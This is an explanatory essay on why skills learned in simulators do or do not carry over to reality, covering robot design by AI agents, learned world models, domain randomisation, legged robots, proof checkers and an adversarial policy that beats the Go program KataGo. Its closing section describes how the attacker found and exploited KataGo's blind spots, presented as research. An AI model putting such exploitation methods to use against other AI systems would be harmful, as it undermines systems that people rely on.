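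Benjamin Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on feedback and learning, writes in *Reticulating Splines*, a post on his blog argmin, that "no one knows" how accurate a simulator must be. Engineers generally think a simple model is good enough if the controller can act quickly and strongly enough, but nobody can say in general how quickly or strongly it must act. Recht mentions a paper on automated driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car did just as well as a more accurate one. But two systems that behave almost identically on their own can behave completely differently once a controller is attached. "Your model needs to be perfect in exactly the right places," he writes, and it is usually impossible to know those places in advance.

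Recordings of the real robot do not always reveal a simulator's errors. Recht points out that an expensive robot always runs with its low-level controllers switched on, to protect the robot and the people near it, so its records describe the robot and the controllers together. For example, suppose that engineers don't know the pole's growth factor, which is 1.5, or the strength of the motor, which multiplies every correction and is really 1. While the controller applies −1.4x(t), their records show only that a tenth of the lean remains after each step. A growth factor of 1.5 and a motor strength of 1 fit these records, but so do a growth factor of 2.9 and a motor strength of 2, because 2.9 − 2 × 1.4 is also 0.1.

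The two models disagree as soon as the controller changes. With a weaker correction of −0.9x(t), the lean shrinks to 0.6 of its size at each step in the first model and grows by a tenth at each step in the second. A simulator can therefore reproduce every past recording and still be wrong about a new policy, unless engineers can add test movements that do not depend on the controller. This matters in practice because training constantly produces new policies.

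### Walking and hammering

Walking transfers from simulators much better than hammering does, even though a foot presses on the floor much as a hand presses on a hammer. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, real materials deform under pressure, their friction changes with speed, and two surfaces can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. To run fast, simulators usually replace this behavior with a few contact points and a simplified law of friction, which can produce unstable grasps and forces that do not exist in reality.

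Part of the reason is that a hammer moves while the floor stays still, but feedback probably matters too. If a foot lands badly, the robot's body tilts, its sensors measure the tilt, and it can often recover with the next step. A hammer blow lasts only a fraction of a second, so the hammer can twist in the grip before the hand has time to respond. This may bend the nail in a way that the next blow will not correct.

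Understanding AI argues that most economically valuable robot tasks are more like hammering than walking. It gives the examples of handling a rope, a half-full glass of wine or a balloon, which nobody can simulate well enough to train a robot. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the data used to train robots, describes a trade-off between simulated and real data. Once developers have built a simulator, it produces robot movements at almost no extra cost, with exact records of every contact and position, but its physics is an approximation. Recordings from real robots have the right physics but require hardware, a human operator and somebody to reset the scene.

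Simulators can still teach robots to handle objects. Aljalbout and colleagues list assembly and rearranging objects on a table among the skills that have transferred from simulators to real robots. Simulator errors are harder to tolerate in these tasks than in walking, but how much harder depends on the object and on whether the robot gets a second try.

### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

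So far the policy has been fixed. In training, the policy is chosen because it scores well in the simulator, which favours policies whose scores are raised by the simulator's errors.

A policy's simulated score is its real score plus an error. For a policy picked at random, the error may be as likely to lower the score as to raise it. But suppose a developer tries 1,000 policies that would all score 50 in reality, and the simulator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The best simulated score will be about 66, and the extra 16 points are all error. Trying a million policies raises the best simulated score to about 74, while real performance stays at 50. The exact figures are only illustrative, because in practice similar policies have similar errors.

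Many training methods find a simulator's errors without relying on luck. Recht describes a method, now called backpropagation, that Arthur Bryson invented in 1962. It calculates how much each control decision affects the simulated cost, then adjusts the decisions to reduce that cost. If too much simulated friction means that leaning further into a turn lowers the cost, the method will adjust the policy to lean further. The calculation does not distinguish between benefits that come from real physics and those that come from the simulator's mistakes. Recht says that fitting a policy to a simulator's quirks is a major danger even for linear systems, the simplest kind that control theorists study.

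In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had AI coding agents design small robots to cross obstacles. The agents chose from a stock of bricks, gears, wheels and motors, and tested their designs in a simulator that the team had set up from public data and estimates. The researchers then built 15 designs that had passed in the simulator and ran them on real obstacles. None got across in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears moved out of mesh. One kind of pin, for example, could resist a twist of 24.5 newton-millimetres in the simulator, but the real pin held only about 4.5.

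This shows that designs selected in a bad simulator can all fail, but not how much of the failure was due to selection. Pins that weak might have ruined almost any design, and the team built no unoptimised designs for comparison.

A later robot from the same experiment is a cleaner case. It had spoked wheels that climbed over a row of round bumps in the simulator, but on the real course the wheels spun against a ridge. The agent that designed it watched the video and lowered the simulated friction between hard plastic and the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, after which the simulated robot failed in the same way. The original success had apparently depended on one number being about 30% too high. (The 0.30 was the agent's estimate from the video, and nobody measured it directly.)

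### 12,774 robots in a simulator and 135 in a workshop

The first 15 robots were a preliminary round. Before the main experiment, one of the agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, corrected the simulator. It asked the researchers for simple measurements, such as how much weight a joint could carry before it came apart, and compared videos of real runs with simulated ones. It then added effects the first version had left out, including bricks that come loose under load, gears that slip and batteries whose voltage drops when the motors work hard.

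The corrected simulator gave the right result for 35 of 38 filmed runs. However, the team had used most of those runs to develop the simulator, and the ten it had set aside for checking had also influenced which changes it kept. New designs were a better test of the simulator. Opus 5.5 and three other agents worked on ten obstacles, including a ramp, a wall, a rope and a seesaw, each at three levels of difficulty. Over the whole project, the agents simulated 12,774 different robots. The researchers built 135 robots by hand, which took an estimated 240 hours.

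The table covers the 86 of these 135 that the agents designed for a single obstacle in the main experiment and that had passed in the corrected simulator.

| Difficulty | Passing designs that the team built | Crossed the real obstacle | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 39 | 30 | 77% |
| Level 2 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Level 3 | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| All levels | 86 | 57 | 66% |

Successes rose from none of 15 designs to 57 of 86. The two sets contained different designs, but the increase is far too large to be luck. The fix was also quite ordinary, since the agent mostly needed to know how strong the joints were and how well the tyres gripped. This is what one would expect if the simulator differs from reality largely in degree, although about a third of the designs still failed.

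The 66% is generous because the real robots had a looser standard for passing. A simulated robot had to succeed from three slightly different starts, while a real robot needed only one success in up to three tries. At the two easier levels, 68% of individual tries succeeded. The figure is harsh in another respect, because the robots had no sensors. Each followed a list of timed motor commands, like the machine that replays its corrections without sensing the pole. A robot that could detect a slipping wheel might have coped with errors that stopped these ones.

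Another part of the experiment suggests that selection contributed to the failures. Each of the four agents also designed one robot to cross all ten obstacles at the easiest level, and the researchers ran these robots on every real course, including those they had failed in the simulator. The four robots crossed 19 of 40 obstacles in the simulator and 19 in reality, though not always the same ones. Two of them did better in reality than in the simulator. Overall, the errors that made robots look too good and those that made them look too bad roughly cancelled out, partly because the standard for success was easier in reality. When the team built only designs that had passed in the simulator, it could find only the first kind of error, because it never tested the robots that the simulator had wrongly failed. Four robots are a small sample, but selection would produce this pattern.

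The team then gave every real failure at levels 1 and 2, with the videos, back to the agent that had designed the robot. The agent could make a small change to its own copy of the simulator. The team's software accepted the change only if the old design then failed in that simulator too. The new design had to pass at least three of five simulations with varied motor strength and timing. When the researchers built and tested the redesigned robots, the number of failures fell from 18 to 5, and the share of passing designs that worked in reality rose from 73% to 93%.

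Nehme and colleagues point out that this measures recovery, because the agents had already seen their robots fail on the same course. It doesn't show that the agents' next design for a new obstacle would work 93% of the time. The researchers think the gain came mainly from redesigning the robot after watching it fail, but they did not test how much came from correcting the simulator.

Recht says that much the same cycle is common in robotics. Engineers deploy a system, see what goes wrong, add a few thousand lines to the simulator and try again. He says this drives older control theorists mad but has worked well so far. The approach does little harm when a failure means a toy robot stuck against a step, but it is much less attractive when the first failure could injure somebody.

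### Simulators learned from video

Instead of writing the physics by hand, researchers can also use a world model, which is a simulator learned from data, usually video. Given a camera image and a series of robot movements, it generates a video of what should happen next. In principle, it could simulate ropes and wine glasses as easily as bricks, because nobody has to write equations for them. However, the video can look convincing and still show the wrong result.

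*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models against recordings of a real robot or human hand picking up fruit, hanging a towel, pouring water or pulling a drawer. The researchers gave each model the first image and the exact movements that followed, then compared the model's video with the recording. In most of the recordings, about 40% of the attempts failed, so a model couldn't do well by always showing success. In one case, the real gripper missed the fruit, but the model showed it picking the fruit up.

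Every model predicted the robot's arm or the human hand better than the object it handled. On a 0-to-100 scale of how closely positions matched the recording, the model Cosmos 3 scored 89 for the arm and 45 for the object in the first 30 seconds of one robot's recordings. Another model, IRASim, scored 79 and 29. The object is harder to predict because its movement depends on contact, while the commands largely determine where the arm goes. A model can also get the arm nearly right and the outcome wrong. In one example, the arm's path matched the recording well, but the model left a drawer open that the real robot had closed.

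The predictions also got worse with time. The table shows the same robot's overall scores, which combine the outcome, the positions and the appearance of the arm and object.

| World model | First 30 seconds | Whole recording, about two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 |

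Cosmos 3 ranked second over the first 30 seconds but last over the whole recording, while IRASim rose from last to second. A short test would therefore be a poor way to choose a model for long tasks. GE-Sim 2.0 held up best, possibly because its design marks the gripper's position directly on the image. Another possible explanation is that its developers had trained it on a closely related robot. On a different robot, its lead in the first 30 seconds shrank from about 20 points to 7. Duan and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right.

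Part of the decline occurs because these models generate a video piece by piece, starting each piece from their own earlier output, so a mistake in one piece carries over into those that follow. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) describes 11-second videos in which such errors built up until a cup lost its shape and became a blur. It proposes training the model on its own multi-step predictions so that it learns to keep them stable.

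Some scores fall faster than others as a simulation runs longer. *WorldOracle* also scored models on whether each attempt ended with the right result, such as fruit in the gripper. For one model of human hands, this score stayed at about 56 over the two minutes, while its score for positions fell from 57 to 24. In *WorldRoamBench* (2026), which tests world models that a user can move around in, the average overall score fell less, from 63 on short sequences to 54 on long ones. That overall score includes a physics component that is the same at every length, so the other components must have fallen by more on average.

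A two-minute decline matters most to people who want to train or test a robot on whole tasks inside a world model. If the model shows successful grasps where the real gripper would miss, a policy could also exploit the error and earn rewards for fruit it would never pick up. A robot that uses the model only to compare its next few movements is less affected, because it can take a new camera image after each movement and start the next prediction from that image.

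## Training across many varied simulators

A policy trained in a single simulator can learn to depend on that simulator's errors. Domain randomisation reduces this risk by training the policy in thousands of different simulators. If simulated friction is sometimes 20% too high and sometimes 20% too low, a trick that works only at one value will usually fail, and training will discard it. No single simulator has to be accurate, as long as the real world falls within the range they cover.

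Engineers first list the simulator settings they are unsure of, such as friction, the mass of each part, the delay between a command and the motor's response, and, if the robot has cameras, the lighting. They give each setting a range, often around a measured value. At the start of every training episode, the computer draws a new value for each setting and keeps it until the episode ends. The policy does not receive these values. Training adjusts one policy to maximise the average of J(π, E_ξ), where ξ is the list of drawn values and E_ξ is the simulator with those values. The engineers then copy the policy to the real machine and run it.

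*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) reports a test of how random variation in simulated training images affects a neural network's ability to estimate a cube's orientation from three camera images. A network trained without the variation was off by about 4° in the simulator and 129° in reality, which is about as bad as random guessing. A network trained with random lighting, colours and camera positions was off by 6.5° in the simulator and 7.8° in reality.

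### Wide ranges and memory

Widening the ranges makes them more likely to include reality, but it can also make a policy too cautious. A wheeled robot that must be able to stop within a metre can drive at about 4 metres per second on a dry floor but only 1.4 on ice. Suppose one training episode in ten takes place on ice, the robot earns a point for each metre per second, and it cannot tell the floors apart. If a crash scores worse than −22, driving slowly everywhere gives the higher average score. The robot will then drive at 1.4 metres per second even in a warehouse that never has ice.

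A policy with memory can avoid some of this caution, because it can work out its conditions from what has happened so far. In the pole-balancing model of the previous section, suppose the growth factor is known to be 1.5 but the motor's strength, b, could be anything from 0.5 to 2:

x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + b·u(t).

A policy without memory that always applies −kx(t) keeps the pole up across this whole range of motor strengths only if k is between 1 and 1.25. If the real motor has a strength of 1, a policy with k in that interval leaves at least a quarter of the lean after each step, while k = 1.5 would remove all of it. If the range ran from 0.4 to 2.5, no single k would work.

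A policy that remembers its last correction can calculate the motor strength, b. If the pole leans by 1 centimetre and a correction of −1 leaves it leaning by 0.5 centimetres, b must be 1, and the next correction can be exactly right. With noise, the calculation takes several steps. Nobody programs this formula into a neural network, but training across many motor strengths rewards any network that learns an equivalent calculation.

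### When theory guarantees transfer

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved that a policy can transfer well without any real-world training if certain conditions hold. They measured the policy's loss, which is how far its real-world score falls below the best possible real-world score. On a task of H steps worth up to one point each, the loss can range from 0 to H.

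Their main conditions are demanding. One of the simulators must match reality exactly, the policy must have memory, and training must find the policy with the highest possible average score. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other within D steps on average. Given M simulators, and leaving out constants and slowly growing terms, the loss is then at most about

D × √(M³H).

If the task becomes 100 times longer, this limit grows only tenfold, so the loss per step falls to a tenth. The loss per step falls because the policy needs time to identify which simulator it is in, but then benefits for the rest of the task.

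Part of the proof works as follows. Suppose some policy, perhaps one that experiments first and then acts on what it learns, loses at most C points in every simulator. Training finds the policy with the highest average score, so that policy's average loss is also at most C. Its losses across all M simulators therefore add up to at most M × C. No loss can be negative, so the trained policy loses at most M × C points in the simulator that matches reality.

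Like the simulation lemma, the formula describes a worst case and guarantees little for realistic numbers. With 100 simulators and D = 10, it limits the loss on a 10,000-step task to a million points, although the most anyone could lose is 10,000. The limit falls below the largest possible loss only after about 100 million steps, or more than three weeks of continuous work at 50 decisions a second. The result is more useful for showing which conditions matter.

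One condition is that mistakes must be reversible, which is why the proof needs D. If a robot has to learn how slippery a glass is by lifting it, it may drop the glass before it has learned anything. Chen and colleagues show that without this condition the loss can grow in proportion to H, in which case a longer task does not help.

Settings such as friction can take infinitely many values, so the chance of drawing the real values exactly is zero. The proof therefore requires that some draws land close to the real values and that the policy scores similarly in simulators with similar settings. The main term in the limit is divided by the probability of a close draw. If widening the ranges cuts that probability from 10% to 1%, this term becomes ten times larger, which is another drawback of ranges that are too wide.

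### OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand

Choosing the ranges by hand is slow, so Akkaya and colleagues automated it. Training began in a single simulator, based on measurements of the real robot hand. From time to time, the program moved one setting to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres.

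The team first tried this on a simpler task, turning a block in the hand to one requested position after another. Each trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time.

| How the team chose the ranges | Average successes in the simulator | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, narrow | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatically, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
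| Automatically, wide | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, wider | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatically, widest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the manually chosen ranges and the wide automatic ones, because both policies trained for about 14 days with the same computing power. They scored almost the same in the simulator, but the automatic version did about five times better on the real hand. The two policies with the widest ranges trained longer and with more computing power, so the table does not show how much of their advantage came from the wider ranges. Each real-hand score is an average of only ten trials.

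Wider ranges improved transfer here. This need not contradict the example of the slow robot on the dry floor, because this policy had memory and its ranges widened only as fast as it could handle them. When the researchers fixed the ranges from the start, the policy took longer to learn with wider ones, and they suspected that it would never learn a hard enough task.

Ordinary software worked out which faces of the Rubik's cube to turn, and the policy only had to move the fingers. The policy trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The researchers then gave the real hand ten attempts at a sequence of 43 moves, counting face turns and flips of the whole cube. This sequence was as hard as solving a fully scrambled cube. With a special cube that reported the angles of its faces, the best policy got at least halfway in 60% of attempts and finished in 20%. When it had to read the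 face angles from camera images as well, it got at least halfway in 20% and never finished. A policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged fewer than two moves.

The team also looked for evidence that the policy used its memory to infer the conditions it was operating in. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds each. Wiping the memory partway through made the next flip slower again. The researchers then trained a second network to predict from the policy's memory whether the current cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy started at chance and rose to over 80%, although nobody had trained the policy to record the cube's size.

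The policy was also most likely to drop the cube early in a trial, when it still had little information about the trial's conditions. Dropping the cube ended the trial, so it was the kind of irreversible mistake that Chen and colleagues' proof excludes.

### Measuring motors and racing drones

Engineers usually try to make a simulator more accurate before they randomise it. In a process called system identification, they record the real machine and adjust the simulator's settings until it produces the same movements. Akkaya and colleagues did this for their robot hand and found that it improved performance considerably.

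Adjusting a simulator's settings cannot help if its equations are wrong, as they often are for motors. Aljalbout and colleagues note that most simulators treat a motor as responding instantly and in proportion to the command, whereas real motors lag and have slack in their gears. Hwangbo and colleagues (2019), in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, replaced the motor equations in their simulator with a small neural network that learned to predict the forces produced by commands. They trained it on less than four minutes of recordings of a real four-legged robot, ANYmal, moving its legs. With 12 motors each measured 400 times a second, this gave over a million training examples.

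A learned correction can also cover everything that a simulator gets wrong about a machine, as it did for Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) first trained Swift's policy in a simulator. They then flew the real drone round the track while a motion-capture system recorded its path. They fitted models to the differences between the recordings and the simulator, added these corrections to the simulator, and continued training. The policy learned to race in a simulator, but it needed real data to transfer to the real drone.

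Swift was faster than human champions on a known track but less able to cope with disruptions. It raced three champions over three laps of a seven-gate course and won 15 of 25 races, including 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, a former Drone Racing League champion. It also set the fastest time. Of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and only two from being slower. Human pilots could sometimes carry on after a crash, but Swift had not been trained to recover from one. Its vision system also relied on the track looking much as it had before, so a change in lighting could make it fail.

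### Teachers with hidden information

A simulator can give a policy information that no real robot has, such as the exact shape of the ground and the forces on each foot. A real robot's cameras cannot show how deep mud is, for example. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) used this information to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to walk outdoors without vision. Training the policy directly, without the extra information, had failed because the policy got too little useful feedback to learn in a reasonable time.

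They therefore trained two policies, a teacher and a student. The teacher received the hidden information about the terrain and learned quickly. The student learned from the teacher's example but received only current and past measurements that the real robot could make of its joint positions and body motion. If a foot stopped earlier than expected, the student could detect this from the measurements and learn to lift the foot higher, as the teacher did. The terrain also became more difficult during training as the policy improved.

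All the simulated ground was rigid, but the real robot crossed mud, snow, loose rubble and thick vegetation. It walked at 0.45 metres per second on moss and 0.34 on mud. An earlier, hand-designed controller reached 0.20 on both and could not get through vegetation. With the new controller, the robot also climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres while carrying 10 kilograms, nearly a quarter of its weight, although the controller had never been trained with a load. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the new controller operated two robots through four 60-minute underground missions without a failure.

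A blind robot has to touch a step to find it. Miki and colleagues added cameras and laser sensors, which detect terrain before the robot touches it but can register tall grass as solid ground. According to *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022), their policy learned from the sensor readings how much to rely on them. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) describes the robot's 2.2-kilometre hike up and down Mount Etzel in Switzerland, over wet rock, tree roots and slopes of up to 38%. The robot finished in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner suggests for people. It never fell, but it did stop to have its batteries changed and a detached shoe fixed.

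These projects combined so many methods that it is hard to tell how much randomisation contributed. Xie, Da and colleagues found in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* that a policy for the Laikago, another four-legged robot, could transfer without randomised physics or any adaptation on the real robot. Earlier work with the same model of robot had suggested otherwise. Randomising the physics is therefore not always necessary for walking, perhaps because feedback at every step corrects many of the simulator's errors.

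### Learning from real failures

Even a carefully trained robot will fail in ways its engineers didn't expect. A single failure is too little data to retrain a large network, and repeating it many times on a real robot could break something. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) uses each failure to create new simulated training scenes.

Huang and colleagues' robot predicts the result of each action in simple terms, such as "the box is on the shelf", and registers a failure if the result differs. It then rebuilds the scene in a simulator and repeats the action there. If the simulated result matches the real one, the failure is a distribution gap, because the simulator was right and suitable training in it could have prevented the failure. The program then generates many scenes that resemble the failed one, chooses actions whose results the robot is least sure of, and trains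 on the outcomes. They report that this beat several other methods on tasks such as tidying a shelf.

If the rebuilt scene gives a different result from reality, the simulator is wrong, and more training in it could reinforce the error. *Fail2Progress* identifies such cases but leaves them to other methods. One way to handle them is to correct the simulator from video before redesigning the robot, as the MIT team did with its brick robots.

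### Walking and handling objects since 2025

Most of the strongest recent results in robot walking still start with training in simulation. He, Zhang and colleagues (*Attention-based map encoding for learning generalized legged locomotion*, 2025) trained policies in simulation for a four-legged robot and a humanoid to pick out safe places to step. They then ran both robots on real courses with few footholds, including some unlike any in training. Such courses are harder to cross than mud, where a misplaced foot usually does little harm.

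More athletic movements have needed some real data. In *ASAP* (2025), a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia trained a humanoid in simulation to copy famous athletes' jumps and celebrations. They recorded the real robot's attempts, trained a network to correct for the difference between simulated and real motion, and resumed training in the corrected simulator. The final policies followed the intended movements more closely than policies that relied on domain randomisation or system identification.

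Real recordings play a much larger part in training robots to handle objects. The company Physical Intelligence (2025) tested its system π0.5 in three homes that were not in its training data. The system controlled a wheeled robot with two arms that put dishes in the sink, tidied bedrooms and made beds. The training data included about 400 hours of recordings in which people controlled such robots to do household tasks in about 100 other homes. The company also used recordings of other real robots, spoken instructions from people, and pictures and text from the web, but it did not use a simulator.

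The π0.5 project still supports the main idea behind domain randomisation. The company varied the number of training homes and found that the robot performed better in unfamiliar settings as the number grew. With about 100 homes, it performed nearly as well as a version trained in the test settings themselves. Variety seems to have prepared the robot for new homes much as varied simulators prepare a policy for reality, except that someone had to take a robot to each real home.

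Later in 2025, the company trained a successor, π*0.6, on the model's own real-world attempts, including failures and corrections by human operators. On some of the hardest tasks, this roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the work done per hour. It folded laundry in real homes and made espresso. The training follows the same idea as Huang and colleagues' method, except that the practice took place on a real robot.

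Simulators still help robots learn to handle objects when developers combine simulated data with real data. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri and colleagues, 2025) found that adding simulated examples to real ones improved performance on real tasks by 38% on average, even though the simulated scenes differed noticeably from the real ones. According to Ye and colleagues, early general-purpose robot models learned mainly from recordings of real robots, while recent ones increasingly mix these with simulation, video of people and material from the web.

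### Where transfer stops

When a policy works on a real robot without further training, its skill must have come from the simulator. Lee and colleagues' robot never touched real ground during training, yet it walked better on moss and mud than a controller engineers had designed for the same robot. This is strong evidence against the idea that a skill learned in simulation has no more effect on the world than a simulated fire. Lee and colleagues point out that people could previously have argued that simulators were too crude to prepare a robot for mud and snow.

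It is less clear why training on rigid ground was enough. Soft mud is a very different material, but the robot detects it only through its effects, such as a foot that sinks, slips or sticks. Rigid bumps and slippery patches can produce similar effects, so the student policy may have already learned suitable responses. If this explanation is right, training has to cover the effects that a policy will need to correct, but not their causes.

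Other effects are missing from every simulator in the set, however widely the engineers vary the settings. The pole controller in the previous section became unstable when its sensor readings arrived one step late. Training with growth factors from 1.2 to 1.8 would not prepare it for this, because no growth factor acts like a delay. The engineers would have to think of the delay and add it to the settings they vary.

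This problem is harder with soft objects. If a simulator treats every object as rigid, a simulated towel will never fold, however much its friction and weight are varied. Aljalbout and colleagues describe learned corrections for simulators whose basic assumptions are wrong, including one for a soft, air-driven robot arm, but these corrections need recordings of the real system. Contact between fingers and hard objects is easier to simulate, but even there the best cube-turning policy finished a full scramble in only two of ten attempts. Ye and colleagues add that recordings of touch, and of robots failing and recovering, are still scarce.

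Domain randomisation also usually keeps conditions fixed within each episode, whereas a real floor can become wet while a robot is crossing it. Akkaya and colleagues tested this in simulation by suddenly changing the physics while their policy was turning the cube. This increased failures more than wiping the policy's memory did, probably because the policy kept acting on what it had learned about the old conditions. It recovered after a few more flips if it had not already dropped the cube.

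## Games, proofs and code, where the simulator is exact

In some tasks, the simulator and the real setting follow identical rules. A computer that practises Go against itself uses the same rules as a tournament, so its transition model contains no errors and there is no dynamics gap. If simulated competence were unreliable only because simulators are inaccurate, it should be very hard to find situations where a system trained on such a task fails.

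### Tasks with exact rules

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A program can apply these rules exactly, but it can only approximate the friction between a hand and a hammer.

Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, has made mathematics a similar task. At each point in a proof, Lean lists the statements that still need proving. A mathematician or AI system proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it or updates the list. When the list is empty, a small core program checks the whole proof. In the terms used for the bedroom heater, the list is the state, the proposed step is the action, and the transition model assigns a probability of 1 to a single next state. The same program checks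 proofs in training and in use.

Programming languages such as Python also have precise rules. A function that sorts a list correctly in a training environment will sort the same list correctly on a customer's computer if both run the same versions of the relevant software.

The simulation lemma implies that a policy's simulated and real scores are equal if the simulator makes no error in any single step, however long the task lasts. But this assumes three things that exact rules don't guarantee: the real task starts from the same kinds of situation as the simulated one, any other people or programs involved behave the same way, and the reward is the same.

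Even Lean can have an objective gap. It checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody has to translate that statement from ordinary mathematics. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so the claim that a − b + b always equals a is false in Lean. A mathematician who forgets this may write a formal statement that differs from the intended theorem and prove that instead.

### Why mathematics and programming moved first

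Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI thinks that small gaps between simulation and reality explain why AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi by playing millions of games against itself, and its skill carried over to games against people. A language model can likewise write programs or proofs in training, and a computer can check them with little computation. Lee notes that language models struggled with basic arithmetic four years ago, but in 2026 they solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. In his view, developers know how to reach superhuman performance on any task they can replicate in a training environment.

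Other people are so hard to simulate that Lee doubts AI agents will take over law, finance, social work and architecture in 2027 the way they took over software engineering in 2026.

One reason to doubt his forecast is GDPval, a test of professional work that OpenAI released in 2025. It gives a model documents that describe a task and asks for a new document. For example, the model might get a spreadsheet of purchase orders and have to list the likely data-entry errors. Professionals compare the result with a human expert's work without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released the test, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. Lee puts today's best models above 85%. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 429*, suggested GDPval could become for the whole economy what the SWE-bench test had been for programming.

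A GDPval task covers only part of a job. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that experiments are rarely both highly controlled and realistic. It adds that a camp director and a city community centre employee might choose quite different tasks to represent recreation work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) praises the care that went into GDPval but says that using benchmarks to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs is fundamentally flawed.

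A stronger reply to Lee is that developers can train models on real people instead of simulating them. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, does this with its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, agree with Lee that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They therefore release a version of Composer to users, turn the users' reactions into rewards, adjust the model and test it before releasing it again. They can repeat this as often as every five hours. In a trial with Composer 1.5, this raised the rate at which edits stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

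These gains are modest, and conditions at Cursor are unusually good for the method because it has many users, who typically react within an hour. A lawyer may have to wait a year to find out whether a settlement offer was wise, and few clients would want to be part of the training. Lee says that learning by trial and error is much slower and more expensive in real use than in simulation, at least for robots. Cursor's experience suggests that for office work this depends on how quickly and cheaply a job produces feedback. Some office jobs may be closer to programming than Lee expects.

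The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a different explanation for why office work is changing slowly, which Zvi discusses in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Patel thinks the main obstacle is that models do not keep learning on the job. If he is right, even a perfect simulator of an average office might not be enough, because an employee has to learn how one particular office works. Lee's and Patel's explanations could both be true, and GDPval can't distinguish between them because its tasks involve neither a client who reacts nor months of experience in the same job.

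### A weak opponent that beats a superhuman program

Go should be one of the safest cases for Lee's argument, because the rules are exact and the winner is always clear. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program looks ahead before each move. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits", and with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

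Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker started from random play and faced fixed copies of KataGo, which could not learn from their defeats. The researchers started with early, weaker versions and switched to stronger ones as the attacker improved. The attacker could also query KataGo's network to predict its replies.

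The researchers' first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. But a new attacker trained against the repaired version found a different weakness.

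The new attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the repaired KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. It won 97.3% against the original version, so the repair had not caused the weakness. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

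The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, which is a lot for such a weak player, but it learned to exploit one particular opponent rather than to play well in general.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones. A human professional with that handicap would almost never lose. Others have since used ring attacks to beat several other leading Go programs.

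### Why practice against itself missed the rings

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation for the attack in the comments on the post *Go has been un-solved*. To judge whether a group of stones is in danger, a player has to count its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points, one layer at a time. Wu suggested that it adds up liberties along a chain of stones. This works if the chain has branches but can fail if it closes into a ring, because the count may go round and include the same liberties twice. In the positions he checked, breaking the ring usually corrected KataGo's judgement, even when the inner group remained surrounded.

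Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. Let p be the share of games that such a ring decides, a the win rate in other games, and b the win rate in ring games. The overall win rate is

(1 − p)a + pb.

If p is 0.001, losing every ring game lowers the overall win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training only weakly favors replacing a counting method that works almost everywhere else. The attacker wins by bringing p close to 1 and doesn't need to change a or b.

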